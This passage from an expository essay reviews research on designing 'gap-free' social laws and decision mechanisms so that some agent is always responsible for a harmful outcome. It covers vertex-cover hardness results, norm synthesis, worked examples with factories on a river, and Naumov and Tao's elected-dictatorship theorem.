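The best useful reduction keeps three bans, one from each pair, and L1 is one of the eight ways to choose them. The best gap-free reduction keeps only one ban, which can be any of the six. Keeping a1 gives L3.

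With three factories, anyone can find these covers by eye. For larger problems, Shi and Naumov rely on known approximation algorithms, which are fast but may return more bans than necessary. The simplest one picks a set that contains no chosen points, chooses all of its points, and repeats until every set contains a chosen point. *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover* describes this algorithm as standard in undergraduate courses.

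If no set has more than k points, taking whole sets gives a cover at most k times as large as the smallest possible one. This is because the sets that the method picks have no points in common, so any cover needs a different point for each of them.

Starting from L0, this method does badly in most rows of the table. If the reduction has to remain useful, the method takes all three pairs and lifts no bans. But making a1 safe requires only the ban on c1, so the method can take only that ban from the set. The algorithm keeps the smallest result, a law with one ban, which is the best possible.

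The algorithm does less well if it starts from a ban on all nine actions. To make b1 safe, the law has to ban either a1 or c1, but the algorithm keeps both bans. The same happens for every other action, so the algorithm returns two bans where one would be enough. The designer can then remove the unnecessary ban by lifting bans one at a time.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

Finding the smallest vertex cover is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

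Shi and Naumov show that finding the smallest useful law is just as hard, by turning any hypergraph into a game. The game has as many agents as the largest set has points, and each agent can choose any point in the hypergraph as its action. Each set has one prohibited outcome, in which the agents together choose exactly the points in that set. A law for this game is useful exactly when the points it bans form a vertex cover, so a fast way to find the smallest useful law would also find the smallest vertex cover quickly.

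For gap-free laws, they add an agent who can either protect or stay neutral, and they let everyone else stay neutral too. Three kinds of outcome are prohibited:

- the extra agent protects, and the others bring about one of the original disasters
- one of the original agents takes an ordinary action, and everyone else stays neutral
- everyone stays neutral

Suppose a law bans only ordinary actions. Neither an ordinary action nor staying neutral can be safe, because everyone else may lawfully stay neutral. Only protecting can be safe, and it is safe exactly when every original disaster includes a banned action. The law is therefore gap-free in the new game exactly when it is useful in the old one, so finding the smallest gap-free law is at least as hard as finding the smallest useful law.

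Shi and Naumov prove that, for n agents, their approximation algorithm returns at most n times the minimum number of bans. They also state that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor below n for useful laws, or below n − 1 for gap-free laws. The two bounds differ by one because of the extra agent.

These limits are less certain than the theorems suggest. They depend on a 2008 result by Khot and Regev, and Shi and Naumov note in a footnote that this result holds under the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and nobody has proved it. It concerns puzzles in which the value of one variable determines the values of the variables linked to it. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the links can hold at once from those in which hardly any can.

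Weaker limits hold without the conjecture. Dinur and colleagues prove that when every set has k ≥ 3 points, guaranteeing a factor below k − 1 is NP-hard. Using their result instead of Khot and Regev's lowers each of Shi and Naumov's limits by one.

*Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (Karthik C.S. and Minzer, 2026) removes most of the difference. It proves the full limit of k without the conjecture when k is at least 4, and a limit of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, when k = 3. Karthik C.S. and Minzer obtained the proofs from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro and then rewrote them for other researchers to read. The paper came out only in September 2026, so it is sensible to let other specialists check it before relying on it.

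The table shows what each result implies for the design of laws. It is NP-hard to guarantee any constant factor below the one given.

| Result | Useful laws | Gap-free laws |
|---|---|---|
| Khot and Regev, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true | n, for 2 or more agents | n − 1, for 3 or more agents |
| Dinur and colleagues | n − 1, for 3 or more agents | n − 2, for 4 or more agents |
| Karthik C.S. and Minzer | n, for 4 or more agents; 2.41 for 3 | n − 1, for 5 or more agents; 2.41 for 4 |

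Shi and Naumov give the algorithm's guarantee for gap-free laws as n, but their definitions support a slightly better one, n − 1. Making one agent's action safe involves only the choices of the other n − 1 agents, so each set to cover has at most n − 1 points. The full hypergraph has larger sets, but the algorithm can leave them out with one exception, because every action that a useful law leaves lawful is safe. The exception is when the smallest gap-free law bans every action. The designer started with that same law, so the algorithm can't return anything larger. With the better guarantee, the algorithm does as well as any fast algorithm can in the worst case, provided that the n − 1 limit holds. The search that began with nine bans and returned two instead of one shows that, for three agents, the algorithm can be off by the full factor of two.

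### When the problem is easier, and when the list is too long

These limits all concern worst cases, and the games behind them are unusual because all the original agents share the same actions, so a single ban restricts everyone. The factories share no actions, which makes the problem easier.

If each agent has its own actions, every prohibited outcome contains exactly one action from each agent's list. In *Nearly Optimal NP-Hardness of Vertex Cover on k-Uniform k-Partite Hypergraphs*, Sachdeva and Saket (2011) study hypergraphs of this type, where the points fall into k groups and every set has one point from each. They report that László Lovász found a method that comes within a factor of k/2 of the minimum, and that a computer can find the exact minimum in polynomial time when there are two groups.

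This helps a designer of gap-free laws because making an action safe involves only the other n − 1 agents, so the factor of k/2 becomes (n − 1)/2. With three agents, there are only two groups, and the smallest gap-free law is easy to find. Adding agents makes the problem hard again. Sachdeva and Saket prove that guaranteeing a factor below k/2 − 1 + 1/(2k) is NP-hard, and this threshold is always less than 1 below the factor Lovász's method achieves.

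In practice, the length of the list of prohibited outcomes may be a bigger obstacle. The check and the approximation algorithm both run in time polynomial in the length of that list, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose the river can still absorb the waste of two factories a day, and more factories open. With three factories there are 3 prohibited outcomes, with four 27, with five 153, and with six 639. With seven, the fish die whatever the factories do. Ten agents with ten actions each can produce ten billion outcomes.

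A designer can sometimes shorten the list by describing the harm differently. With six factories, all 639 prohibited outcomes involve at least three factories dumping on the same day, and there are only 60 combinations of three factories and a day. A law that bans at least one factory's dumping in each combination is certain to be useful.

Counting bans also gives them all equal weight, though some are usually more burdensome than others. A ban may not burden a factory if it falls on a day when the factory is normally closed. Shi and Naumov point out that vertex cover algorithms exist for points with different weights, so a designer can weight each ban by its burden and look for the law with the lowest total burden instead of the fewest bans. The method of taking whole sets is unsuitable for this because it takes every point in a set, however burdensome the corresponding ban.

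### Rules for systems that run over time

In the river example, each factory makes one choice per cycle and the law stays the same. Many real systems run continuously, and a good rule for them may depend on what has happened so far. Computer scientists call the automatic design of such rules norm synthesis. They have mostly aimed to prevent bad outcomes, not to make sure that someone is responsible for them.

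*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) gives the example of a junction where one driver travels north-south and the other east-west. At each step, each driver can go or wait, and they crash if both go. A suitable rule works like a traffic light, banning one driver from going at one step and the other at the next. The north-south driver can then keep crossing without risking a crash, which could not be guaranteed without the rule.

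The junction needs no rule by Shi and Naumov's standard, because waiting is a safe action for both drivers. If both go and crash, both are responsible. However, a driver who wants to be certain of avoiding a crash may have to wait forever. A gap-free law guarantees that some agent can prevent the harm, but that agent may have to give up its own goals to do it. The factories avoid this problem only because the model requires them to dump in every cycle, so they can't choose to do nothing.

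Alechina and colleagues focus mainly on how much of a burden rules impose. If one of the drivers is driving an ambulance, stopping them might be a burden of 100 and stopping the other driver a burden of only 1. A designer can try to limit the burden of the worst single step or the average burden over time. The choice matters because a short pandemic lockdown, for example, imposes a very heavy burden while it lasts but may impose little on average.

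One way to find a rule is to add an imaginary agent whose moves are sets of bans, then look for a strategy for that agent. The time needed to find any rule that achieves the objective can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and much faster than that for complicated objectives. Limiting how restrictive the rule can be at any single step makes the search no harder.

There may be no rule with the lowest average cost. In the example that Alechina and colleagues use to prove this, a rule with a memory of n states can bring the average cost down to 1/n, so a larger memory always allows a lower cost, but no finite memory brings it to zero. For some types of objective, though, a designer can get as close to the lowest possible cost as they like.

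Agents cannot break these rules, just as people without an account cannot log in to a computer system, so nobody can be legally responsible for anything. But instead of aiming to prevent the harm outright, the method can aim to give a particular agent a strategy that prevents it whatever the others lawfully do, which is very close to making that agent a principal agent. By applying the method to each agent in turn, a designer could probably find rules that restrict agents little and leave no gaps over time. Alechina and colleagues don't discuss this use.

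Sometimes nobody can write down the prohibited outcomes in advance, but there are records of how agents have behaved. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each record is labelled good or bad, and looks for a rule that agents broke in every bad record and in none of the good ones. In its example, heavy lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. A ban on lorries going faster than 15 miles per hour on that street fits all the records, and drivers directly control their speed. Banning crashes would be pointless, because drivers don't directly control whether they crash.

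This is a stricter standard than usefulness. A useful law ensures that every disaster involves a violation, but it can also ban harmless behaviour, as L0 and L1 do. Sometimes no rule of the kind that Dell'Anna and colleagues consider fits all the records. Deciding whether one does is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a limited change to an existing rule would make it fit all the records. This second problem is the closest one in their work to reducing a law.

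A designer can also write rules while the system is running. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, describe IRON, a program that detects undesired states, such as collisions, and adds rules to prevent them from recurring. It measures how often obeying a rule turned out well and how often breaking it led to trouble. In their experiments, IRON needed 30% to 70% fewer rules than an earlier program, and it still worked when agents were liable to break the rules in half of their decisions.

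Morales and colleagues also consider a looser approach, in which the designer tells agents which states to avoid and lets them decide how. They note that each agent might then have to solve a complicated problem to work out what to do, and that agents might have to communicate to settle on the same solution, which takes time they may not have. A gap-free law leaves similar freedom, but with a safe action to fall back on.

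If all three factories dump on day 2 under L3, the fish die even though everyone obeyed the law. Shi and Naumov would hold b and c responsible and keep the law as it is. A program like IRON would probably treat the same event as a sign that the rules are inadequate, and add bans until obeying the rules was enough to keep the fish alive.

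## What the weaker guarantee saves, and who bears the cost

A gap-free law usually needs fewer bans than a useful one, but the number of bans doesn't measure how often the harm will happen or how much freedom the agents gain. Shi and Naumov count bans and give no figures for either. We can calculate some from their definitions if we add an assumption about how the agents choose.

### The chance that the fish die

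Suppose each factory independently picks one of its lawful days at random. With no law (L4), the fish die in 3 of 27 equally likely profiles, a chance of 1 in 9. Under L3, which bans only factory a from dumping on day 1, they die in 2 of 18 profiles, also 1 in 9. Under L2, they die in 1 of 12 profiles. Under L1 and L0, the fish are safe as long as everyone obeys.

L3 doesn't change the risk because it only affects which day factory a picks. Whatever that day is, b and c each have a 1 in 3 chance of picking it, so the chance that both do is always 1 in 9. L2 lowers the risk to 1 in 12 because a and b can now pick the same day only if it is day 3. They both pick it a quarter of the time, and c picks it too in a third of those cases.

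Factories may also break the law. The last column of the table assumes that each factory ignores the law one time in ten and then picks one of the three days at random.

| Law | Bans | Chance that the fish die if everyone obeys | Chance if each factory ignores the law one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| L3 | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| L2 | 2 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| L1 | 3 | 0% | 2.3% |
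| L0 | 6 | 0% | 0.3% |

(Under L1, for example, the fish die on day 1 only if a ignores its ban and picks that day, which has a chance of 1 in 30, and b and c pick it too, each with a chance of about 48%. The other two days work the same way.)

The last column favours L0. Its three extra bans mean that it takes at least two offenders to kill the fish, although they are unnecessary if everyone obeys, since the fish then survive under L1 too. A designer who cuts a law down to the fewest possible bans also removes this protection. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable a society of robots is to rogue members, but they leave the question for later work and assume that everyone obeys.

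A gap-free law with few bans can even make harm more likely. In the example of the doctor who prescribes drug X or Y and the dentist who gives painkiller P, Q or R, X is dangerous with P or Q, and Y is dangerous with R. If both choose at random and there is no law, the patient is harmed in 3 of the 6 combinations. Banning Y alone closes the gap, because the dentist then has a safe choice, R, and is responsible for any harm. But a dentist who still picks at random now harms the patient two times out of three. Banning X alone would also close the gap and would reduce the risk to one in three, but counting bans doesn't distinguish the two laws, since each has one. Banning both X and R would prevent the harm entirely, while still allowing both combinations that are harmless under the ban on X (Y with P and Y with Q).

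Random choice is a poor model of a dentist who knows the rules. Under the ban on Y, a dentist who knows that R is the only safe painkiller will presumably give R. The protection therefore depends on how the dentist responds to being responsible, because the ban gives the dentist a way to prevent the harm but does nothing else to reduce it.

### More factories on the river

The gap-free law looks much better with three factories than on a river with more. Shi and Naumov don't work out larger cases, but a general formula follows from their definitions.

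Suppose n factories each dump once in a cycle of m days, and the fish die if more than r of them dump on the same day. Assume r is less than n, because otherwise there is no danger, and n is at most mr, because otherwise the fish die whatever anyone does. Also assume the law must let every factory dump on at least one day of the cycle.

A useful law can let at most r factories dump on any given day, because if it allowed more, they could all lawfully choose that day. It therefore has to ban n − r factories on each day, or m(n − r) bans over all m days.

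A gap-free law can designate one factory as the principal agent and one day as its safe day. On that day the law can allow only r − 1 of the other factories, since it must also leave room for the principal agent, so it bans n − r of them. On each of the other m − 1 days it can allow r of the other factories, so it bans n − 1 − r. It never bans the principal agent, so the total number of bans is m(n − r) − (m − 1).

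The weaker guarantee therefore saves m − 1 bans, however many factories there are. This is what happens when the cycle has three days and the river can absorb the waste of two factories a day:

| Factories | Possible actions | Bans in the smallest useful law | Bans in the smallest gap-free law | Chance that the fish die with no law and random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 11% |
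| 4 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 63% |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 88% |

With three factories, settling for a gap-free law gets rid of two-thirds of the bans. With six, it gets rid of one-sixth.

The case of six factories is worse than it looks from the numbers alone. Six factories fill every place in the cycle, so the useful law has to assign each one a day. Suppose a and f must dump on day 1, b and c on day 2, and d and e on day 3. The gap-free law lifts the two bans on f and keeps the other five factories to their assigned days. The fish live if f dumps on day 1 but die if it picks day 2 or day 3, in which case f alone is responsible because no other factory had a choice.

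So f gains only permission to kill the fish. The other five can't lawfully move, so f has nobody to negotiate with. Shi and Naumov's case for gap-free laws, that agents can negotiate harmless plans which a useful law would forbid, therefore doesn't apply here. Both laws allow the same single harmless plan. But on the original river, going from L1 to L3 adds eight harmless plans and two fatal ones. Three factories use only half of the river's capacity, so they have something to bargain over.

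The two laws may give f equally strong reasons to stick to day 1. If f dumps on day 2 and kills the fish, it is legally responsible under the timetable and counterfactually responsible under the gap-free law. Its reasons differ only if breaking the law carries a heavier penalty or f cares about obeying for its own sake.

Five factories lose all choice of day, while the sixth keeps its choice but carries all the responsibility for a lawful disaster. Freeing any one of the six from the timetable gives a law with ten bans, so the designer has to choose which one to free on grounds other than the number of bans.

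One option is to take turns. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues describe a producer who can serve one customer at a time and two customers who keep placing orders. If a fixed rule forbids serving one of them in that situation, that customer waits forever. Without a rule, the producer might still neglect one of them forever. A rule that changes over time solves the problem by making the producer alternate between the customers or serve them in the order they asked. Finding such rules automatically takes exponential time in the worst case. The factories could likewise rotate their places in the timetable, so that no factory is always stuck with the least convenient day. A rotation set out in advance by law is as stable as a fixed timetable.

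The formula also shows that a law can stop working when a new factory opens, because both kinds of law need m more bans for each extra factory. L3's single ban is enough for three factories but leaves a gap when a fourth opens. Hao, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Minimal Effective Normative Systems with the Help of Lightweight Formal Methods*, offer a sensible procedure for this. They search for a minimal set of rules that prevents the harm among a few agents, check whether it still works with more agents, and then try to prove that it works for any number. Their rules are meant to prevent harm, but the same procedure would suit gap-free laws.

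### A law that one factory cannot obey

The formula assumed that every factory may lawfully dump on at least one day. Without that assumption, a designer who counts bans may end up with an absurd law that bans factory a from dumping on any day and doesn't restrict the other factories at all.

This law technically meets the definitions of useful and gap-free, because every disaster includes a banned action. With a three-day cycle, it needs three bans for any number of factories, whereas six factories would otherwise need ten or twelve. In general, it has the fewest bans of any gap-free law whenever an ordinary useful law would have to keep at least two factories away each day, so an algorithm that minimizes only the number of bans would choose it.

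The law does not protect the fish. Factory a breaks it in every cycle, and the others can dump whenever they like. If three factories pick days at random, the fish die 1 time in 9, the same rate as with no law.

Legal responsibility also stops making sense under this law. Holding someone responsible for breaking a rule assumes that they could have kept it. Factory a could have abstained from dumping on day 2, but only by committing a different offence on day 1 or day 3, so it had no lawful option. The designer has in effect picked factory a as the scapegoat in advance, because nobody else can ever be responsible. Its constant offence excuses b and c, and would excuse a sluice keeper who left the gate open.

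Shi and Naumov's method of lifting bans from an existing law avoids this, as long as the first law leaves everyone a lawful action. They think designers can usually find such a law, because real agents tend to have a default action that avoids undesirable outcomes. A law that permits only these default actions is useful. The factories have no default action, since each must dump in every cycle, but a harmless timetable such as L0 serves the same purpose.

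A more direct solution is to write the requirement into the definition of a law. Huang and colleagues rule out any norm that forbids every combination of actions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, require the law to allow an agent at least one action in every state. In the river example the two conditions are equivalent, because a combination of actions is lawful exactly when each action in it is lawful.

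Sometimes no law meets the requirement. In the game of heads and tails, for example, no law is acceptable unless the designer treats the two players' actions as different. Finding no law is better than adopting one that everyone is bound to break, because the designer then learns that bans on shared actions cannot solve the problem.

### Leaving agents able to reach their goals

Leaving each agent at least one lawful action is a weak requirement. A law that made every factory dump on its least convenient day would meet it.

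Shoham and Tennenholtz set a stronger requirement. Their designer chooses a set of important states, such as the places in a building where a robot might need to go. They call a law useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other by a lawful plan that is guaranteed to work whatever the other agents lawfully do. They reject a ban on all movement, which would prevent every collision, because no robot could then reach its destination.

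They also compare laws that meet this condition. One makes all the robots follow a single winding path through every point of a grid. Every robot eventually arrives, but it may have to travel round the whole grid to reach an adjacent point. A more complicated law, for robots that can see their immediate neighbours, divides the grid into one-way streets and lets each robot plan its own route. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey as long as the grid is wide takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone, and often less. Both laws prevent every collision, so the choice between them depends only on how much each burdens the robots.

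Fitoussi and Tennenholtz separate two types of goal. A safety goal must hold whenever everyone obeys the law. A liveness goal belongs to a particular agent, who must have a lawful way to guarantee it but need not use it. This distinction describes exactly what a gap-free law gives up. L1 treats the survival of the fish as a safety goal, while L3 treats it as a liveness goal for factories b and c.

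The weaker guarantee can leave an agent with several liveness goals worse off, because it ensures a lawful way to achieve each goal but not all of them at once. Suppose b wants the fish to live and also has an order that requires it to dump on day 3. Under L3, b can guarantee that the fish live by dumping on day 1, or fill the order by dumping on day 3, but it can't guarantee both. A useful law that let b dump on day 3 would let it achieve both without trusting anyone's promise. If the designer knows the factories' goals and expects them to stay the same, a well-chosen useful law may leave nobody worse off.

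There is more reason to minimise bans where goals are likely to change. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. They expect minimal laws to work better when the environment changes, and perhaps to be easier to enforce. But a problem can have several minimal laws, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz don't regard minimality as the final test.

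They also consider simplicity, which depends on how many kinds of situation an agent has to tell apart to obey. On a country road with one lane in each direction, drivers may overtake if nothing is coming the other way. At night, with unreliable headlamps, forbidding overtaking altogether would probably be safer. That law is more restrictive, but a driver can follow it without seeing far ahead.

Minimality and simplicity can conflict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of robots moving between stations on a ring. If every robot always moves clockwise, none of them collide and each one eventually reaches every station. A robot needs no sensors to follow this law, but it has no choice about what to do. A minimal law lets a robot stay still unless another is directly behind it, and back up if the two stations behind it are free. This gives the robots much more freedom, but they must be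 able to see what is behind them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the ring is both simple and minimal, although they find one that is both for robots on a grid.

Gap-free laws have a similar problem. Under L1, a factory that knows only its own banned day can do its part to keep the fish alive. Under L3, factory b also has to know about the ban on a to recognise its own safe day. On the river with six factories, f has to know on which day the other five have left room for it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's formal measure would not capture this, because a factory on the river is always in the same situation when it chooses. Still, the designer has reduced the number of bans by making the principal agent find out more.

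### What a count of bans leaves out

Shi and Naumov suggest weighting each ban by its burden. This solves only part of the problem, because using a safe action can also be burdensome, and weights on bans don't count that burden.

Suppose the designer can ban factory a from dumping on either day 1 or day 2. Factory a would lose 1 unit under the first ban and 2 units under the second. Either law is gap-free, since factories b and c can safely dump on whichever day a has to avoid. But b and c would each lose 10 units by dumping on day 1 and nothing by dumping on day 2. Minimizing total weight would mean banning a from dumping on day 1, which saves a single unit but leaves b and c with a safe action they have good reason not to use. It would be better to look first for a safe action that some agent can take without losing much, and then for the bans that make it safe.

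*Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) treats the design of laws as an optimisation problem in which laws have implementation costs and the designer may have several objectives with different priorities. Hao and colleagues describe a version that scores a law by the benefit of the objective it achieves minus the cost of implementing it. They also mention "conservative" laws, which change the existing system as little as possible, on the theory that people accept a law more easily if it doesn't disturb their habits.

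Scoring a gap-free law in this way is harder than scoring a useful one. A useful law achieves its objective if everyone obeys, but a gap-free law does so only if the principal agent also chooses to act safely, so the designer has to predict that choice. Shi and Naumov say they do not yet consider incentives. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out a similar omission in earlier work on social laws, which assumed that agents would obey. If each agent has a different designer, following the law may be irrational for some agents.

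To see how much incentives can matter, suppose that under L3, factories b and c each lose 1 unit by dumping on day 1, which is their only safe action. They don't care about the fish, but each pays a penalty if it is responsible for a disaster. Factory a picks day 2 or day 3 with equal probability.

If the penalty is less than 4 units, L3 is worse than having no law. When all three factories avoid day 1, one that dumps on day 2 kills the fish only if both of the others pick that day too, which happens 1 time in 4. The expected penalty is then less than the 1 unit it would cost to be safe, so neither b nor c will ever use day 1. The fish die a quarter of the time. With no law, they would die only one-sixth of the time, because a would sometimes dump on day 1, away from the other two.

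If the penalty is 10 units, b and c do better. There is one pattern in which both behave alike and neither would gain by changing, and in it each of them dumps on day 1 60% of the time. The fish then die 4% of the time. If b and c instead split a single penalty of 10 units between them, each uses day 1 only 20% of the time, and the fish die 16% of the time. (It would also be stable for one of them always to use day 1 and the other never to. The fish would then be safe, but the two factories would have to settle which of them gives way.)

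With two principal agents, one factory can still save the fish if the other doesn't act, but each can also hope that the other will. On the river with six factories, f can't hope for this because it knows that the fish will die if it picks day 2 or day 3. Any penalty larger than the extra cost of day 1 is therefore enough to make it choose day 1.

Prevention is therefore the better aim when the harm is irreversible or too large for anyone to pay for, because the threat of a penalty means little to an agent who couldn't pay it. It is also better when the safe action is expensive, when the agent who has it may not recognise it, or when the extra bans forbid few or no additional harmless combinations. In the case of the doctor and the dentist, for example, banning R as well as X removes the danger without forbidding any more harmless combinations. A gap-free law makes more sense for the original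 river, provided that the government can restock it, the factories can talk to each other, and at least one of them can use its safe day without losing much.

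## Closing gaps by changing who decides and in what order

The game of heads and tails, which prohibits matching choices, has no acceptable law as long as the two players share the same actions. An easy solution that needs no bans is to have one player choose first and show the other the result. The second player can then always avoid a match, and is responsible if the choices match anyway.

This solution changes the decision mechanism, that is, who chooses what, in which order, and which outcome results. A designer can change the mechanism where bans would be too restrictive or would not work. The simplest change is to have the agents choose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones chose.

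### Choosing in turn

Jiang and Naumov give the example of Ann, Bob and Charles, who enter a salsa competition as a team. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from each team have to wear the same colour. The three forget to coordinate. Ann wears red, Bob wears white and Charles wears blue, so the organisers disqualify them.

If they chose at the same time, nobody is responsible, because none of them had a choice that was sure to save the team. Whatever colour Ann picked, both men might have picked others, and neither man could be sure of matching her. In 12 of the 27 possible combinations neither man matches her, and all 12 are responsibility gaps.

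Suppose instead that Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles. Bob can see Ann's colour and match it, and if he doesn't, Charles still can, so both men are responsible if the organisers disqualify the team. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible. She can match either man, but neither man can prevent disqualification on his own, because she might pick a colour that neither of them is wearing.

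| Order of choice | Responsible if the team is disqualified |
|---|---|
| All at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob, Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann, Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

The last order closes the gap without causing diffusion of responsibility, in which two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome and each can leave the problem to the others.

Having agents choose in turn never creates a gap that wasn't there when they chose at the same time. An agent who can be sure of preventing the harm without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing some of them. For the same reason, choosing in turn cannot remove existing diffusion. If two factories kill the fish only when both dump, each can save the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible whichever goes first.

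Road rules work partly by setting the order in which drivers act. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) mentions give-way signs, time of arrival at a junction, and priority for traffic from the right. Each determines which driver must wait and see what the other does, and the driver who must wait is responsible if they crash.

Having the three factories on the river choose in order also closes the gap, without any bans. Suppose factory a commits to a day, then b, then c. Factory b can save the fish by picking a different day from a. If it doesn't, c can still save them by picking another day. If the fish die, b and c are both responsible, just as they are for a lawful disaster under L3. The drawbacks are that the factories must make binding choices in turn, and that factory a gets the first pick of the days and is never responsible.

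With a fourth factory, this no longer works. If the first three all pick day 1, the fish will die whatever the fourth does. Yet none of the three could have been sure of saving them. Even if the third had picked day 2, the fourth could have joined the first two on day 1.

No order closes the gap in the clemency example, where the board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can no longer save him. The board couldn't have been sure of saving him either, because the governor might have refused. Reversing the order only swaps their roles. Setting an order helps in only one of the three ways the petition can fail. If the first to decide supports it and the second refuses, the second is responsible.

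Both gaps have the same cause. The board can guarantee the execution but not the prisoner's survival, and the third factory is in the same position once the first two have picked the same day. To close such a gap, a designer has to change both what the agents can decide and when they decide.

### Someone with the final say

One way to close the gap would be to let either the board or the governor grant clemency alone. If the state then executed an innocent prisoner, both would be responsible, since either could have saved him. But this creates another gap if the board frees a murderer. The governor could not have prevented his release, and the board could not have been sure of preventing it, because the governor might have freed him anyway.

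Naumov and Tao work out which mechanisms have a responsible agent whichever way the decision goes. They describe a mechanism as a tree. At each point, every agent takes an action, and the actions together determine the next point, though some agents' actions may make no difference. Every branch ends in Yes or No. An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite.

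Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a point if, from there, the agent could guarantee either outcome, Yes or No. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though the dictator can differ between courses. They prove that, when there are only two outcomes and everyone knows which point the process has reached, a mechanism is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

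The procedure for launching nuclear missiles shows how demanding this is. Nobody in it is a dictator, because the President and the two officers can each prevent a launch but none of them can guarantee one. One gap arises when the President withholds the order, and another when the President gives it but at least one officer fails to turn the key. An officer who fails to turn the key is not responsible for the result, because the other officer might have done the same.

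The second example is a United States Senate with just two members, a Republican and a Democrat, who vote by paper ballot. If they disagree, the Vice President breaks the tie and is therefore a dictator. If they agree, the process ends without reaching a dictator, and nobody is responsible. For example, if both vote No, either senator could only have forced a tie by voting Yes, and the Vice President might then have chosen No as well. A mechanism that includes a dictator can therefore still have a responsibility gap if the process can end before the dictator decides.

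In the third example, a university dean can decide Yes or No, or pass the decision to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No member of the committee is ever responsible, because the other two can always outvote them. The dean is a dictator at the start and so is responsible for all four possible endings, including the two in which the committee decides. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate unpopular decisions. Under this test, delegating does not free them from responsibility.

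This seems hard on the dean and easy on the committee. If all three members vote to hire someone they know to be a fraud, only the dean is responsible under this test, even if the dean didn't know about the fraud. The test identifies the one person who could have prevented the appointment without anyone's help, but most people would want to blame the committee too.

The condition is milder than the word "dictatorship" suggests. For example, a committee making a recommendation that a dean then approves or overturns is an elected dictatorship. The theorem rules out group decisions in which nobody ever has the power to settle the matter alone, including ordinary majority voting by three people. Voting openly and in turn doesn't help, because if the first two agree, they have decided the matter before anyone becomes a dictator.

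Avoiding diffusion of responsibility has a similar consequence. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that two agents making a decision can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator. With more than two agents, any mechanism that avoids diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

### Why a gap-free mechanism needs a dictator

One half of the proof shows that if the process passed through a point where some agent was a dictator, that agent is responsible, because they could have guaranteed the opposite outcome.

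The other half uses the fact that if one agent can guarantee Yes at some point, no other agent can guarantee No at that same point. Otherwise both agents could do so, and the process would have to end in both Yes and No.

In any course of events in a gap-free mechanism, somebody is responsible for the result, so at some point somebody had a sure way to get one of the two results. Call the agent who had this power at the first such point a, and suppose that a could guarantee Yes. The aim is to show that a could also guarantee No from the same point, which would make this agent a dictator.

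Suppose a had no sure way to get No. Let a carry on from there with its strategy for getting Yes. After each of a's moves, the others can act so that a still has no sure way to get No. Otherwise, that move would have started a sure way to get No, which a doesn't have. If they all play this way, the process ends in Yes.

Nobody is responsible for this Yes. Before the point in question, nobody could guarantee either Yes or No. After it, agent a could never guarantee No, and neither could anyone else, because a could guarantee Yes throughout. This contradicts the requirement that a gap-free mechanism have someone responsible for every result, so a must have been able to guarantee No as well.

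### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires someone to be responsible for Yes and someone for No. If only one result is bad, a designer doesn't need an elected dictatorship. For example, the missile procedure has no gap if the only bad result is a launch that should not have happened.

The salsa team shows the difference between the two requirements. When Ann chooses last, she is a dictator, since she can always either match one of the men or avoid matching both. When she chooses first, the gap for disqualification closes without a dictator. If Bob then matches her colour, the team qualifies, and nobody could at any point have guaranteed its disqualification. Under Naumov and Tao's theorem, this would count as a gap, but it is a gap in responsibility for a success, which the team has no reason to mind.

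A gap-free law does not need a dictator, because Shi and Naumov require a responsible agent only for prohibited outcomes. Under L3, for example, factories b and c can each guarantee that the fish live, but neither can guarantee that they die.

However, many decisions can go wrong in two ways. A state can execute an innocent prisoner or release a dangerous one, and a university can hire a fraud or reject its best candidate. If the designer wants someone to be responsible whichever mistake occurs, the theorem applies in full.

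It fails again when there are more than two outcomes. Naumov and Tao give an example with a third outcome, "Maybe", in which one agent can prevent any particular outcome but nobody can guarantee one. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose the dean vetoes one of three candidates. At the same time, without knowing about the veto, the head of department decides whether the job goes to the first or the second of the remaining two in alphabetical order. Whoever gets the job, the dean could have vetoed that person and is therefore responsible. But neither the dean nor the head can guarantee a particular candidate the job.

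With two outcomes, a veto on either one is the same as the power to choose the other, because ruling out Yes leaves only No. With three, a veto is much weaker. A designer who doesn't want to give anyone the final say can add a third option, such as postponing the decision, and give one agent a veto over each result. This works only if the third option is a possible final outcome. If postponing always leads to a later vote between Yes and No, the full process still has two outcomes and the theorem applies to it.

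### When the person deciding lacks information

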